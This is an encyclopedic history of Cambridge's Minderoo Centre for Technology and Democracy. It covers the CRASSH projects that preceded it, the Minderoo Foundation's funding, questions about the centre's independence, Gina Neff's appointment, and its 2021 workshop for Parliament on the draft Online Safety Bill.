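# The founding and early years of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge

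## Cambridge research on technology and democracy before the centre, 2013 to 2019

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) is a research group at the University of Cambridge that studies the power of digital technology companies and how democracies can hold them to account. It launched formally in September 2021 under its executive director, Gina Neff, with money from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy. By then, Cambridge academics had been working on democracy and the internet for eight years, through a series of shorter projects that mostly shared a host institution and two leading figures.

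### CRASSH as a host

The host was the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities, or CRASSH, which the university set up in 2001 to get scholars from different faculties talking to one another. CRASSH takes in visiting fellows, supports small research networks, and houses larger projects whose postdoctoral researchers move on to other posts when the work ends. By its twentieth anniversary it had hosted almost 30 of these larger projects and run more than 4,000 public events, according to *Expanding the Conversation*, its brochure for potential donors.

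A few of them later became independent. CRASSH was an early home to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats that could destroy humanity or its civilisation, such as engineered pandemics. It also housed the early research that became the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the opportunities and consequences of artificial intelligence. These two independent centres gave CRASSH a precedent to show potential funders of a new one. CRASSH also had experience of a foundation funding a whole centre. CRASSH's *Introducing Giving Voice to Digital Democracies* announced a project on the social impact of AI communications technology, to begin in October 2018. The project belonged to a Cambridge centre that the Humanities and Social Change International Foundation was funding for five years.

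### Conspiracy and Democracy

The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, funded the Conspiracy and Democracy project, which ran at CRASSH from 2013 to 2018. Its directors were the historian Richard Evans, the Cambridge politics professor David Runciman and John Naughton. Runciman wrote regularly for the *London Review of Books* and by 2017 was lecturing on how democracy might end. Naughton was a systems engineer by background and an emeritus professor of the public understanding of technology at the Open University, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Professor John Naughton* profile. He also wrote the technology column in *The Observer* and had published a history of the internet in 2000.

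According to CRASSH, the three wanted a "natural history" of conspiracy theorising rather than to debunk particular theories: when such theories appear, how they have changed over the centuries, and how they relate to real conspiracies. They hired seven postdoctoral fellows and drew on history, political theory and network engineering. The final showcase, recorded in CRASSH's *Conspiracy and Democracy* (2019), was similarly varied. Evans spoke on the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, which was forged to look like evidence of a Jewish plot. The anthropologist Nayanika Mathur spoke on big cats and climate change in India, and Naughton on how digital technology had brought conspiracy theories into the mainstream.

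The clearest example of why conspiracy theories matter to democracy is one Naughton gave his newspaper readers in *Conspiracy theories, the Internet and democracy*. After 1918, many Germans believed that civilians at home had betrayed an undefeated army. The Nazis made this conspiracy theory part of their account of the Weimar Republic, and it helped to bring down a democratic state.

The project also measured belief in the present. After two earlier polls in 2015 and 2016, the team commissioned a much larger one from the polling company YouGov, which questioned 11,523 adults online in nine countries in August 2018. National samples ran from 1,003 people in Portugal to 2,171 in Britain, YouGov reports, and the pollsters weighted each one to match the country's adult population. The main results appeared that November in the University of Cambridge's *Brexit and Trump voters more likely to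 believe in conspiracy theories*. Almost half of Hungarians (48%) thought their government was hiding the truth about immigration, as did 35% of Germans, 30% of Britons and 21% of Americans. Belief in a secret group that runs the world ranged from 12% in Sweden to 42% in Portugal. The widest gaps, however, were between voters within one country:

| Voters | Government is hiding the truth about immigration | Muslim immigration is part of a plan to create a Muslim majority | Rejected every theory in the poll |
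|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit | 47% | 31% | 29% |
| Remain | 14% | 6% | half |
| Trump | 44% | 41% | 16% |
| Clinton | 12% | 3% | half |

Hugo Leal, one of the postdoctoral fellows, concluded that conspiracy theories had become "mainstream rather than marginal beliefs". That conclusion depends heavily on which survey question is used. A person can suspect ministers of hiding immigration figures without believing in any plot, and roughly three-quarters of respondents in Britain, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Hungary said they distrusted ministers. Belief in a planned Muslim majority is a stricter test, and the partisan gap on that question is just as striking. Leal's colleague Hugo Drochon pointed out that belief in a secret world government tended to be higher in more unequal countries with weaker democracies, although nine countries are too few to establish much.

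One set of results anticipated the centre's later interests. In every country except Germany, about half of respondents got news from social media, and those who did were less likely to reject all the theories. People who got news from YouTube in particular were more likely to hold anti-vaccine beliefs in the United States and to deny climate change in Britain. YouTube may have persuaded some of these viewers, and others may have gone there because they already distrusted newspapers and broadcasters, but the poll cannot show which came first.

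### Technology and Democracy

Naughton and Runciman ran a second project at CRASSH, on the technology itself. They compared their position with that of the people of Mainz in 1477, two decades after Gutenberg began printing there, who could not have guessed how the press would change the world. According to CRASSH, they proposed to ask whether this was a third industrial revolution and whether it was increasing inequality. They also planned to ask whether computing and robotics would displace middle-class jobs and how democracies would cope if so, whether privacy could survive surveillance by governments and corporations, and whether legislation could keep up with technical change.

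Daniel Wilson, a historian on the project, set out to test the claim that the digital revolution had no precedent. According to CRASSH's description of his project, he planned to use historical comparisons to ask whether, and in which ways, "we have been here before". Wilson had already written on the "machinery question", the argument in industrial Britain over what machines would do to workers. Visiting fellows included David Vincent, a historian of privacy, and Frank Pasquale, an American law professor who had written a book on the hidden algorithms of finance and internet search.

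Technology and Democracy was one of three projects in the Cambridge Centre for Digital Knowledge, along with the Concept Lab and the Digital Society project. The people behind the Centre for Digital Knowledge argued that the digital humanities had first digitised old materials, then become a discipline of their own, and now had to find new ways of understanding in a third phase. They placed this third phase under two headings, "Digital Epistemology", which concerns knowledge, and "Digital Society". Naughton and Runciman's questions fit more easily under "Digital Society".

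CRASSH calls their project "philanthropically-supported" and names no donor. Its formal dates are uncertain. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's profile of Naughton gives its length as two years, from 2014 to 2016, but the work continued into 2017. CRASSH lists project events from May 2015 to 24 November 2017, and three of the visiting fellows came in the spring of 2017.

### Evidence on the Investigatory Powers Bill

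These academics came closest to government in their work on surveillance law. Naughton joined the debate soon after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data American and British agencies were collecting. In their *Submission to the Intelligence and Security Committee Privacy and Security Inquiry*, Naughton and Thomas Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford, asked for an end to the bulk collection of metadata, the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. They wrote in a personal capacity.

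Simpson and Naughton started from the norm that a free state does not watch its citizens unless it has reasonable suspicion of a crime. They argued that anyone who wants to change this norm must show that security requires it, and they thought the two usual attempts failed. The first was the claim that privacy had already vanished online. They replied that people who agree to give their data to a company have not thereby agreed to give it to the state. The second was the claim that terrorism had become more dangerous, but they pointed out that since 2000 it had killed about as many people in England and Wales as bee and wasp stings had. They admitted that without bulk data the agencies could not search for patterns that might point to unknown future attackers. Investigators could still follow up known suspects, because phone and internet companies would keep the data and release it under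 conditions set in law. They also wanted access to metadata to meet the same legal test as having someone followed, and technical experts to join the lawyers who oversaw the agencies.

In November 2015 the Home Secretary, Theresa May, published a draft Investigatory Powers Bill, which gathered scattered surveillance powers into one law. It would also require communications companies to keep "internet connection records" for twelve months. These records show the websites a person has visited but not the individual pages. Within two weeks, Nóra Ní Loideain, a lawyer and research associate on the Technology and Democracy project, published an analysis on openDemocracy, *The UK Investigatory Powers Bill*. She welcomed much of the draft, including the clearer legal framework, the single oversight body and the decision to deny local councils access to web records.

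Her main objection concerned the evidence for the twelve-month period. The government's published case relied mainly on two studies. In one, officials examined 6,025 child protection referrals over nine months, and in the other, they looked at the mobile devices of about 600 suspects in serious crime investigations. Both studies concerned serious crime, yet the draft would have opened communications data to 46 public authorities for purposes that included tax assessment and public health. Ní Loideain asked why the period should not be three months, six months or two years. May had cited a 2014 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in support of twelve months, but Ní Loideain pointed out that the judges had required objective criteria for whatever period a government chose and had not endorsed any particular one.

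Naughton and Vincent then sent joint written evidence to the committee of both Houses of Parliament examining the draft Bill. Julian Huppert, a Cambridge lecturer and former Liberal Democrat MP whose writing on the Bill appears among the project's publications, also sent written evidence. IBTimes UK later quoted him as calling the evidence that all the powers were needed "thin indeed". CRASSH also credits Ní Loideain with written evidence to the committee, although she does not appear in the committee's published list. She may have contributed through an ad hoc working group that CRASSH mentions. On 5 February 2016, six days before the committee published its report, the project held a public symposium in Cambridge on how to oversee the intelligence agencies.

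The academics got a mixed result. May had compared internet connection records to an itemised phone bill, which helped to justify weaker safeguards for them. The Joint Committee on the Draft Investigatory Powers Bill (2016) rejected the comparison as unhelpful. But it disagreed with the academics on retention, conceding that any fixed period risked being arbitrary but finding that the police had "on balance" made the case for twelve months. Nobody can say how much the Cambridge evidence influenced either decision. According to Defty's *Submission to Joint Committee on Draft Investigatory Powers Bill*, the committee received 148 written submissions and heard 59 people in person. No member of the project was among the 59. Most of the committee's recommendations went into the Bill, according to the *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023). Ní Loideain submitted further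 evidence on the revised Bill that spring, and Parliament passed the Act before the end of the year.

### The Trust & Technology Initiative

In 2018 the university launched the Trust & Technology Initiative, a network for researchers across its departments. In a talk at the opening, published as *Launching the Trust & Technology Initiative*, Laura James said that public worries about privacy, hate speech and automation were fundamentally about "the power of a small set of corporations". She argued that ethical fixes inside existing firms could achieve only a limited amount, because business models and incentives shape what engineers build. She wanted to look at new forms of ownership and what the public sector might build instead. The network also hosted Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard scholar who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism" for businesses that profit from predicting and changing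 people's behaviour.

### How far the centre built on this work

Conspiracy and Democracy is the only project that CRASSH's anniversary brochure says the Minderoo centre "builds on". The continuity in personnel was stronger among the leaders than among the researchers. Naughton co-founded the centre and chaired its advisory board. Of the seven conspiracy fellows, only Leal, a research associate, was on the team introduced by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2022). Wilson and Ní Loideain were not on it either. Ní Loideain had moved to London, and by 2019 she was directing the Information Law and Policy Centre there. Runciman was also not on the staff list, though the centre was promoting a podcast he had made with Naughton.

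The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's questions owed more to the Technology and Democracy project than to the one CRASSH names, but the emphasis changed. The centre defines its problem as the "uncontrolled accumulation of power by technology companies". Naughton and Runciman had held an event on corporate power in June 2015, but corporations appear in only one of their listed research questions, the one on surveillance, alongside governments. Simpson and Naughton had accepted private companies keeping metadata because they worried more about the state, and had set aside "de facto monopolies" as a separate issue. James's 2018 talk is much closer to the centre's starting point.

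Advising Parliament was the earlier method that carried over most directly to the centre, which resumed it with the Online Safety Bill, the British legislation on harmful online content. There is less sign that the centre continued Wilson and Evans's long historical comparisons.

The centre described technology companies as a threat to the natural environment as well as to democracy, and this concern with the environment was almost entirely new. In the earlier projects, climate change came up as a subject of belief and denial, in the YouGov poll and in Mathur's work on India, and James mentioned sustainability once in a list. Neither Conspiracy and Democracy nor Technology and Democracy had set out to study how digital technology affects the environment.

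## The Minderoo Foundation's gift and the setting up of the centre, 2020 to mid-2021

Andrew and Nicola Forrest, an Australian couple who made their fortune in mining, set up the Minderoo Foundation in 2001. Its income comes from dividends on its investment in Fortescue Metals Group, Andrew Forrest's iron ore company, and from Tattarang, the family's private business group, according to the Minderoo Foundation (2021). In 2021 the foundation ran eleven initiatives, on causes including overfishing, modern slavery, childhood cancer and Indigenous employment. It funded the Cambridge centre through Frontier Technology, its programme on the power of large technology companies.

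### What Frontier Technology wanted

The programme assumed that technology companies had become some of the most powerful in history and that the law had not kept up with them. The foundation blamed this gap for health misinformation, the manipulation of vulnerable young people, discrimination and hate speech. It wanted companies to disclose more about how they operate and to answer for the results. It also thought that strong public institutions should protect people, because individual users could not be expected to choose between their rights and taking part in digital life.

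Frontier Technology ran campaigns as well as funding academics. In 2021 it commissioned research by the group Reset Australia, which found that Facebook let advertisers target children as young as 13 with promotions for vaping, gambling, alcohol and extreme weight loss. Facebook said it had changed its policies, but new research that September found that it still approved harmful advertisements. The programme also supported California's Silenced No More Act, which limits the use of non-disclosure agreements to silence victims of workplace discrimination and harassment. The Minderoo Foundation's *Frontier Technology* (2022) described shareholder activism against technology companies and help for small Australian publishers bargaining jointly with Google.

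Most of these campaigns came after the foundation had agreed to fund Cambridge, but the foundation treated the universities and the campaigns as parts of one effort. It wrote in 2021 that Frontier Technology was tackling the companies' power with its "international network of universities and partners", and listed the Cambridge centre among the programme's collaborators.

### The Tech Impact Network

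The foundation announced this network in August 2020, with initial grants of A$20 million (about US$14 million). The money went to five universities in three countries, according to *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global ‘Tech Impact Network’*, a copy of the announcement on the South African website Social TV.

| University | What the grant set up | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy | Not known |
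| Western Australia | Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab | A$4.8 million |
| California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Power | US$2.9 million |
| New York | Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Society | Not known |
| Oxford | Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance | Not known |

Fiona David, the foundation's research chair, said it had stepped in because her team had looked at work around the world on the social and ethical effects of digital technology and found "a massive problem of industry capture". The phrase usually means that a field has come to depend on the companies it is supposed to examine. David thought the field needed to support "key experts and activists" who had been unflinching in their analysis of the industry, and to connect them with one another. The foundation was therefore looking for scholars who were already critical of the companies.

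The network had three themes for its first five years. The first was "tackling lawlessness", which RESET's *How the “Future Says_” Initiative is Working to Hold Big Tech Accountable* explains as the idea that much of what technology companies do is legal only because nobody has yet written the rules. The second, "empowering workers", meant reducing the dangerous, insecure and often invisible work that the industry's supply chain depends on. The third was "reimagining technology", which the Australian lab described as giving technology a "pro-public focus".

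The Western Australian lab, based in a law school, led work on the theme of lawlessness. Its first outside projects dealt with private legal remedies, protections in public law and data handling in professional sport. Oxford put its money into a fund for experimental grants to researchers from many disciplines. UCLA's money went to an existing centre led by Safiya Umoja Noble and Sarah T. Roberts, who wanted to study technology alongside racial justice.

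Cambridge was the first member of the network but did not lead it. On 22 June 2020, almost two months before the announcement, Cambridge Digital Humanities' *Executive Director, Centre for Technology and Democracy* (2020) described the centre as the "first node in a planned international network". Western Australia and the director of its lab, Julia Powles, a technology lawyer who had earlier worked at Cambridge, were responsible for coordinating the whole project. In the University of Western Australia's *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges* (2020), the dean of her law school called the lab the network's headquarters. The University of Oxford's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched* calls Powles the network's "architect".

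In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Minderoo Foundation has since described the purpose of the A$20 million more narrowly, as research on "the societal impacts of AI". In 2020 AI was one subject among several, and the Cambridge plan mentioned it only as something journalists should learn to report on more critically.

### The size of the Cambridge gift

No total for the original Cambridge gift appears to be public. In the biography on his blog, Naughton refers only to "generous five-year funding".

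The amounts for the other universities do not establish how much Cambridge received. MyNewsLA and UCLA both give the UCLA award as US$2.9 million. At the exchange rate in the foundation's announcement, that was worth about A$4.1 million, a little less than Western Australia received. The two awards come to just under half of the A$20 million. The rest had to cover Cambridge, New York and Oxford, and there is no reason to assume that the foundation split it equally, because a fund for small grants and a research centre with its own staff cost very different amounts.

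The centre later published the amount it received from the foundation in a single year, but the five-year total can't be reliably estimated from one payment. The foundation's second gift, made in 2026, was £3 million over three years, according to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together* (2026).

### The original five-year plan

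The centre's first stated mission was to study what digital technologies mean for constitutional democracy and to provide evidence for policy. The University of Cambridge's *The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) at CRASSH* lists five areas of work.

The first and most detailed was public understanding. The founders planned to counter what they called "public ignorance" about how technology affects people and societies, largely through journalism. They named the *Financial Times*, *The Guardian* and *The Observer*, and *The Economist* as the kind of media organisations they would work with. They wanted to help reporters cover technology knowledgeably, use data in their investigations and question the stories the industry tells. One of these was technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path and society has to adapt.

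The second area was the significance and future of work in a world dominated by digital technology. The third was the environmental impact of that technology and how to reduce it. The fourth was trust and accountability in the technology industry. The plan gave no further detail on these three areas, which left the researchers considerable freedom.

The fifth area was more hopeful. Over the previous decade, people in Europe had found creative ways to use digital technology to revive democracy, and the centre would identify and map these and encourage more. It also hoped to become the place where people working on such projects met and shared what they had learned.

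This plan partly overlapped with the network's three themes. Its area on work matches "empowering workers", and its area on democratic uses of technology is close to "reimagining technology". Trust and accountability partly overlaps with "tackling lawlessness", although the plan did not mention law. Journalism and the environment have no obvious counterpart. The emphasis on journalism fits Naughton's own work, since he ran a fellowship programme for journalists at Wolfson College, Cambridge, as well as writing his column.

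By the autumn of 2021 the centre presented its work as four initiatives, on public understanding, work, the environment and trust. The fifth of its original areas, democratic uses of technology, no longer had an initiative of its own.

### The founders and the year without a director

Naughton founded the centre in 2020 with Steven Connor, the director of CRASSH. Connor was a professor of English who had written on Dickens, Beckett, ventriloquism, skin and imaginary machines. He became the centre's academic director, while Naughton chaired its advisory committee, later called the advisory board.

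They planned to hire an executive director to do most of the managing. The post, advertised in June 2020, was full-time and at the level of senior research associate. The director would have day-to-day responsibility for operations, recruitment, research programmes and junior staff, work closely with Connor and the advisory committee, and keep up relations with the rest of the network. The university planned to hold interviews in mid-September and have the director start on 1 October 2020 or soon afterwards.

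The centre did not announce Gina Neff's appointment until 23 September 2021, almost a year after that date. The pandemic may have contributed to the delay, but no public explanation has been found. The centre's published material lists no acting executive director. Connor was the most senior person with a formal role in running the centre during this period, so he was probably in charge, with Naughton as his closest colleague.

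At the same time, the centre advertised two five-year postdoctoral posts, with a deadline of 26 July 2020, and asked for people who could start as soon as possible. Applicants had to propose a project and show how it connected with the five areas of the plan. Methods could range from empirical work to critical theory, and suitable subjects included archives and the effects of digital technology on culture. If recruitment kept to this timetable, the founders chose the first researchers more than a year before their future manager arrived.

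It is not clear when those researchers started. A team was in place by September 2021, when the announcement of Neff's appointment described its research on work, the environment and trust. The centre called April 2021 to March 2022 its "first full year in operation", which suggests it was only partly running before then.

The start date of the funding is also uncertain. The university had money for the director's post until 28 February 2025 "in the first instance". If the funding ran for five years, it would have begun in March 2020, before the centre had advertised any jobs. But a five-year research post that began in the second half of 2020 would have lasted beyond February 2025, so the end date may have applied only to the director's post.

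### The advisory board

The earliest full list of the board is in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Annual report 2021-2022* (2022), so the board's membership in 2020 may have been different. The next two lists are in the centre's *Annual Report 2022-2023* (2023) and *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024).

| Member | Position | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Naughton (chair) | Co-founder of the centre | Yes | Yes | Yes |
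| Steven Connor | Co-founder; director of CRASSH, later at King's College London | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diane Coyle | Economist and professor of public policy, Cambridge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Richard Danbury | Lawyer and journalist, City University, London | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sheila Hayman | Documentary film-maker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emily Bell | Director of a digital journalism centre, Columbia University | Yes | Yes | No |
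| David Runciman | Professor of politics, Cambridge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Julia Powles | Director of the Western Australian lab | Yes | No | No |
| Sarah Wynn-Williams | Chief executive of Frontier Technology, Minderoo Foundation | Yes | No | No |
| Rasmus Kleis Nielsen | Director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, Oxford | No | No | Yes |
| Emma McDonald | Acting executive director of impact missions, Minderoo Foundation | No | No | Yes |

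The first board was strong on journalism, as the five-year plan required. Four of its nine members had ties to *The Guardian* or its sister paper *The Observer*. Naughton was a columnist, and Powles had been a contributing editor. Bell had run *The Guardian*'s websites and was a trustee of the Scott Trust, which owned the paper. Danbury sat on the panel that handled complaints about the paper's journalism.

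Two of the nine board members had close ties to the donor. The annual report includes a paragraph on most members' careers, but for Wynn-Williams it gives only her job at the foundation, so she was presumably there on its behalf. Powles's lab depended on the foundation for money, and she was coordinating the network to which the centre belonged. Neither was still on the board by the 2022–23 report, which gives no reason. The foundation then had no executive on the board, although it was still the centre's main funder.

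A year later, the list again included a Minderoo executive. McDonald had her own qualifications for the role. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Emma McDonald* profile lists more than three decades' experience in law, policy and media, including time as director of public affairs at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation.

The board's influence is harder to judge. Its title suggests that it advised rather than made decisions, and the 2020 job advertisement made the executive director responsible for daily management. The annual reports list the board's members but include no minutes or rules for it.

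### Independence from the donor

The gift addressed David's complaint about industry capture. A centre funded by Google or Facebook would have had an obvious reason to soften its criticism of them, but Minderoo's money came from iron ore and the Forrests' other businesses. The university also advertised the jobs itself and placed the centre under an academic who already ran a large research institute.

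But the foundation was campaigning against some of the companies that the centre studied, and had already decided that they had too much power. In the centre's announcement of Neff's appointment, *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre* (2021), Andrew Forrest spoke of the "harmful and abusive impact" that technology was having on people. It would have been awkward for the foundation if the centre had found that a company's products did little harm, or that a law the foundation wanted would not work. The centre also carried the foundation's name, which tied their reputations together. All five grants set up something with Minderoo in its title, though the Australian lab now appears without it, as the University of Western Australia's *UWA Tech & Policy Lab*.

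The foundation could make its views matter without pressuring anyone, by choosing scholars who already agreed with it, and David's remarks suggest that it did choose this way. This makes its influence difficult to detect. Naughton had spent years writing critically about technology and power, and others at Cambridge had raised the problem of corporate power by 2018, so the gift alone does not explain the centre's outlook. The foundation's money probably changed how many people at Cambridge could work on corporate power, and for how long.

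The centre calls itself independent, but in September 2021 it described itself as "a team of academic researchers at the University of Cambridge". The 2023–24 annual report called it "an independent team", and the centre's website has used the same phrase since. Neither document explains what the independence consists of. The gift agreement would be the best evidence, because it could show whether the foundation had any say over appointments, research topics or publication, but it does not appear to be public.

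The foundation has drawn published criticism, though on other grounds. ScreenHub's *Filmmakers* questioned whether it was equipped to run a fund for films with a social purpose. The article quoted Michael Woodley, head of the Yindjibarndi Aboriginal Corporation, who had fought Fortescue for years, as saying that the foundation had "no moral standing in relation to social impact". The Cambridge centre's independence seems not to have drawn comparable criticism in print, and the centre seems not to have published any detailed defence of it.

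## Gina Neff's appointment, the launch and the first year, September 2021 to March 2022

On 23 September 2021 the centre announced that Gina Neff would be its executive director. Neff, a sociologist with a doctorate from Columbia University, was Professor of Technology and Society at Oxford. She studied innovation, the digital transformation of industries and how new technologies affect work, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Gina Neff*. She had also advised UNESCO and the OECD. She brought expertise in work, one of the less developed parts of the 2020 plan.

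Neff also had links with the technology industry, which are relevant given the foundation's complaint about "industry capture". She had led the team behind the A to Z of AI, an educational website that won a Webby award in 2021. By then it was part of Google's free job-training platform and had reached more than a million people in 17 languages, according to the Women's Forum's *Gina Neff* (2021). She also chaired the board of Bright, a social media company. Despite these links, she said in her statement on taking the job that big technology businesses had become "a major threat to both our democracies and our planet".

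### Research and campaigning

Connor, Naughton and Andrew Forrest welcomed Neff. Connor expected her to increase the centre's research and its effect on the world. Naughton praised her ability to inspire young researchers, several of whom already worked at the centre. Forrest said the centre was "at the heart" of the foundation's effort to examine the harm technology does.

Neff gave the most ambitious account, saying she wanted to reclaim the internet for civil society, develop technologies under democratic control and reduce the technology industry's damage to the environment. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy quoted her as promising to share its research "as we campaign for fundamental change globally".

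Neff's statement committed the centre to the broad conclusion that democratic values should be put ahead of corporate interests, before most of its research had appeared. It is not unusual for academics to campaign, and a doctor who finds that a chemical causes cancer may well press for a ban. But a researcher, unlike a campaigner who starts with a change to bring about, has to be willing to discover that the change is unnecessary or would make things worse. The statement added to the questions that the foundation's own campaigns raised about the centre's independence, although the centre's written evidence to Parliament that autumn was more cautious.

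### The founding date and the launch

The centre was founded in 2020 and formally launched in September 2021. The "first full year" in its first annual report began about five months before the launch.

The launch consisted largely of publicity. In October and November 2021 the centre released a short video on each of its four initiatives and a blog post by each researcher. It also adopted a logo made from the angle brackets used in computer code, with a colour for each initiative.

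### Four themes and a team of eight

The four initiatives came from the five areas of the 2020 plan. By the spring of 2022, the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy had set more specific goals for each:

| Theme | Emphasis in 2020 | Plans for the year from spring 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Public understanding | Better journalism about technology | Research on public attitudes, events and tools for general audiences, policy proposals |
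| Work | The significance and future of work | A report on "access-washing" and guidelines for accessible infrastructure |
| Environment | Technology's impact and how to reduce it | Studies of autonomous systems and data centres, and a tool showing the environmental costs of AI |
| Trust | Trust and accountability in the industry | Alternatives to current digital infrastructure and ways of earning revenue |

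The centre had not yet defined "access-washing", but the word resembles "greenwashing", so it presumably refers to organisations that claim to be more accessible to disabled people than they are. The theme of trust had changed the most. In 2020 it was about whether the industry could be trusted and held to account, but now it covered trust within society more generally. It also included part of the abandoned fifth area, on democratic uses of technology, because the team planned to explore alternatives with groups across society.

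Five of the eight staff were academics: Neff, senior research associate Hunter Vaughan, and research associates Louise Hickman, Hugo Leal and Julia Rone. Irene Galandra Cooper administered the research projects, Jeremy Hughes handled communications and Francesca Barraud was Neff's personal assistant. The annual report does not assign the researchers to themes. Neff publicly represented most of the year's work, including the workshop for Parliament and the study of women and AI. From outside the core team, Naughton led a film project and Ann Kristin Glenster, a law and policy affiliate, wrote up the workshop.

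### The workshop on the draft Online Safety Bill

The government had published the draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021. It would legally require online platforms to protect their users from harmful content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce this. A joint committee of MPs and peers was examining the draft. In the autumn, its chair, the Conservative MP Damian Collins, and its clerk, David Slater, asked the centre to host a workshop with them. The invitation put the centre in a stronger position than the Cambridge academics had held during the 2015 surveillance debate.

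The subject was "safety by design", the idea that companies should build protection into a product from the start instead of dealing with harm afterwards. A messaging app might, for example, prevent adult strangers from contacting children by default. The draft Bill didn't define the term, although the government had issued voluntary guidance on it that June.

Thirty-two people joined the two-hour discussion on Zoom on 13 October 2021. Eight were MPs or peers, seven were parliamentary staff or advisers, five were officials from Ofcom and the department responsible for the Bill, and four were from the centre. The other eight were outside experts. Two came from Match Group, which owns dating apps, and two from the standards arm of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. The rest were Mary Aiken, a psychologist at the University of East London, and representatives of Glitch, a charity that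 opposes online abuse; the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse images; and INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting them. Match was the only technology company present, with nobody attending from Facebook, Google or Twitter.

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Safety by Design Workshop Report* (2021) describes the workshop, which Neff chaired, as a structured conversation without prepared presentations. Glenster warned in the report that the participants had not been able to prepare fully for the directions the conversation took.

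#### What counts as harm

The draft Bill did not make clear which harms a company had to prevent, or how serious they had to be before the law applied. Without knowing this, a company cannot design a product to be safe. Johnathon Purcell of Match wanted the law to recognise harm that builds up over many comments and across several services. Aiken said her research confirmed that repeated exposure had a worse effect, but she asked how anyone would identify such harm or prove its cause in court. When committee members asked whether the Bill needed a definition, no participant answered directly.

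Aiken objected that children from birth to 18 were too varied a group for one set of rules, and wanted age bands based on evidence. Hilary Watson of Glitch criticised the Bill's gender-neutral language, arguing that women receive more online abuse and that this abuse discourages them from speaking and taking part.

#### Who should write the rules

Much of the discussion was about technical standards, which professional bodies write and companies can adopt in many countries. John Havens of the IEEE described standards meant to build human values into engineering. Dushica Naumovska of INHOPE wanted a global code because online harm crosses borders. She also did not want organisations to duplicate one another's work. She and Tracey Breeden of Match both asked for codes that regulators could update quickly.

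The parliamentarians were more sceptical. They saw standards as useful models but insisted that any code have a basis in statute. Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's rights online, made this point with particular care. Breeden suggested giving users tools to decide how much risk to accept, but committee members thought it wrong to make people, especially children, responsible for their own exposure to harm.

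#### How to check compliance

Debbie Abrahams, a Labour MP, asked whether the Bill's enforcement powers would work. Hardly anyone took up the question, and Glenster suggested that the industry participants preferred flexible standards to stricter enforcement. Neff's main point, which she made repeatedly, was that regulators and researchers could not tell whether a company was obeying the law because they lacked access to the companies' data. Breeden replied that disclosing too much could help people who wanted to cause harm. Purcell favoured published transparency reports, which he thought would encourage companies to fix problems before outsiders found them.

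#### The centre's own advice

The written evidence summarised the discussion as a list of recommendations, including a clearer account of harm, well-defined powers for the regulator, product testing before and after launch, data access for outsiders, and a role for marginalised groups in drafting codes. The centre also added its own warnings.

It warned that standards bodies do not answer to British voters, so relying on them could amount to outsourcing Parliament's job. It raised the same concern about letting these bodies choose which marginalised groups to consult. It also argued that flexible standards are very hard to enforce, since a court could hardly apply phrases such as "responsible innovation", though they might suit a policy paper.

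The centre also warned about the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental law that the committee had raised, which would require companies to foresee and prevent harm. It pointed out that if companies faced penalties for harmful posts, with no clear definition of harm, they would have a financial reason to delete lawful speech as well. A tougher law could therefore give companies more power over public debate. This was awkward for anyone campaigning simply for more regulation, and the centre's willingness to raise it is some evidence that it could work independently of its funder's campaigns.

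The centre was still willing to work with standards bodies. After the workshop it wrote a letter with the IEEE to the committee on technical standards and regulation, and it worked on a practical guide to gender-based harms.

### How much the committee took up

The Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill (2021) published its report on 14 December, two months after the workshop. The centre posted its own evidence, *Safety-by-Design in the Draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), online the same day. In its annual report, the centre later wrote that the start of the committee's report "clearly recognised" the workshop, and that the committee had adopted many of its recommendations, including detailed definitions of harm, clarity about the regulator's powers and the involvement of marginalised groups in writing codes.

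The committee did move in the same direction on harm. It recommended replacing the draft's broad clause on content harmful to adults with a duty to reduce risks that the Bill would define. It also wanted Ofcom to produce a mandatory code on safety by design. The subject was still under discussion in March 2022, when the UK Government replied in its *Government Response to the Report of the Joint Committee* (2022).

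But these similarities do not show that the centre changed the committee's mind. Collins and Slater had approached the centre, so they were already interested in the subject. During the workshop, committee members also questioned the lack of a definition of harm and insisted on a statutory basis for codes, so the centre's recommendations on these points partly repeated the committee's own views. An acknowledgement in the report would establish only that the centre helped with the inquiry. The workshop probably did more to put MPs in touch with practitioners and expose gaps in the draft than to provide new recommendations.

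### Women, work and AI

In its first year, the centre's main publication on work was *The Effects of AI on the Working Lives of Women*, released on International Women's Day, 8 March 2022. Neff wrote it with researchers from Oxford, in partnership with UNESCO, the OECD and the Inter-American Development Bank. It came out less than six months after her appointment and had Oxford co-authors, so the research may well have started before she moved.

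The study covers the stages of women's working lives, from the skills that employers ask for, through hiring, to training and promotion. It introduces the problems at each stage and does not include a new experiment or survey. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, its main finding was that AI brings women both opportunities and difficulties, because it affects women and men differently in paid work, care and domestic employment. This is plausible, since men and women often do different jobs and different shares of care, but it is too general for a government to judge whether AI helps or hurts women more, or in which occupations.

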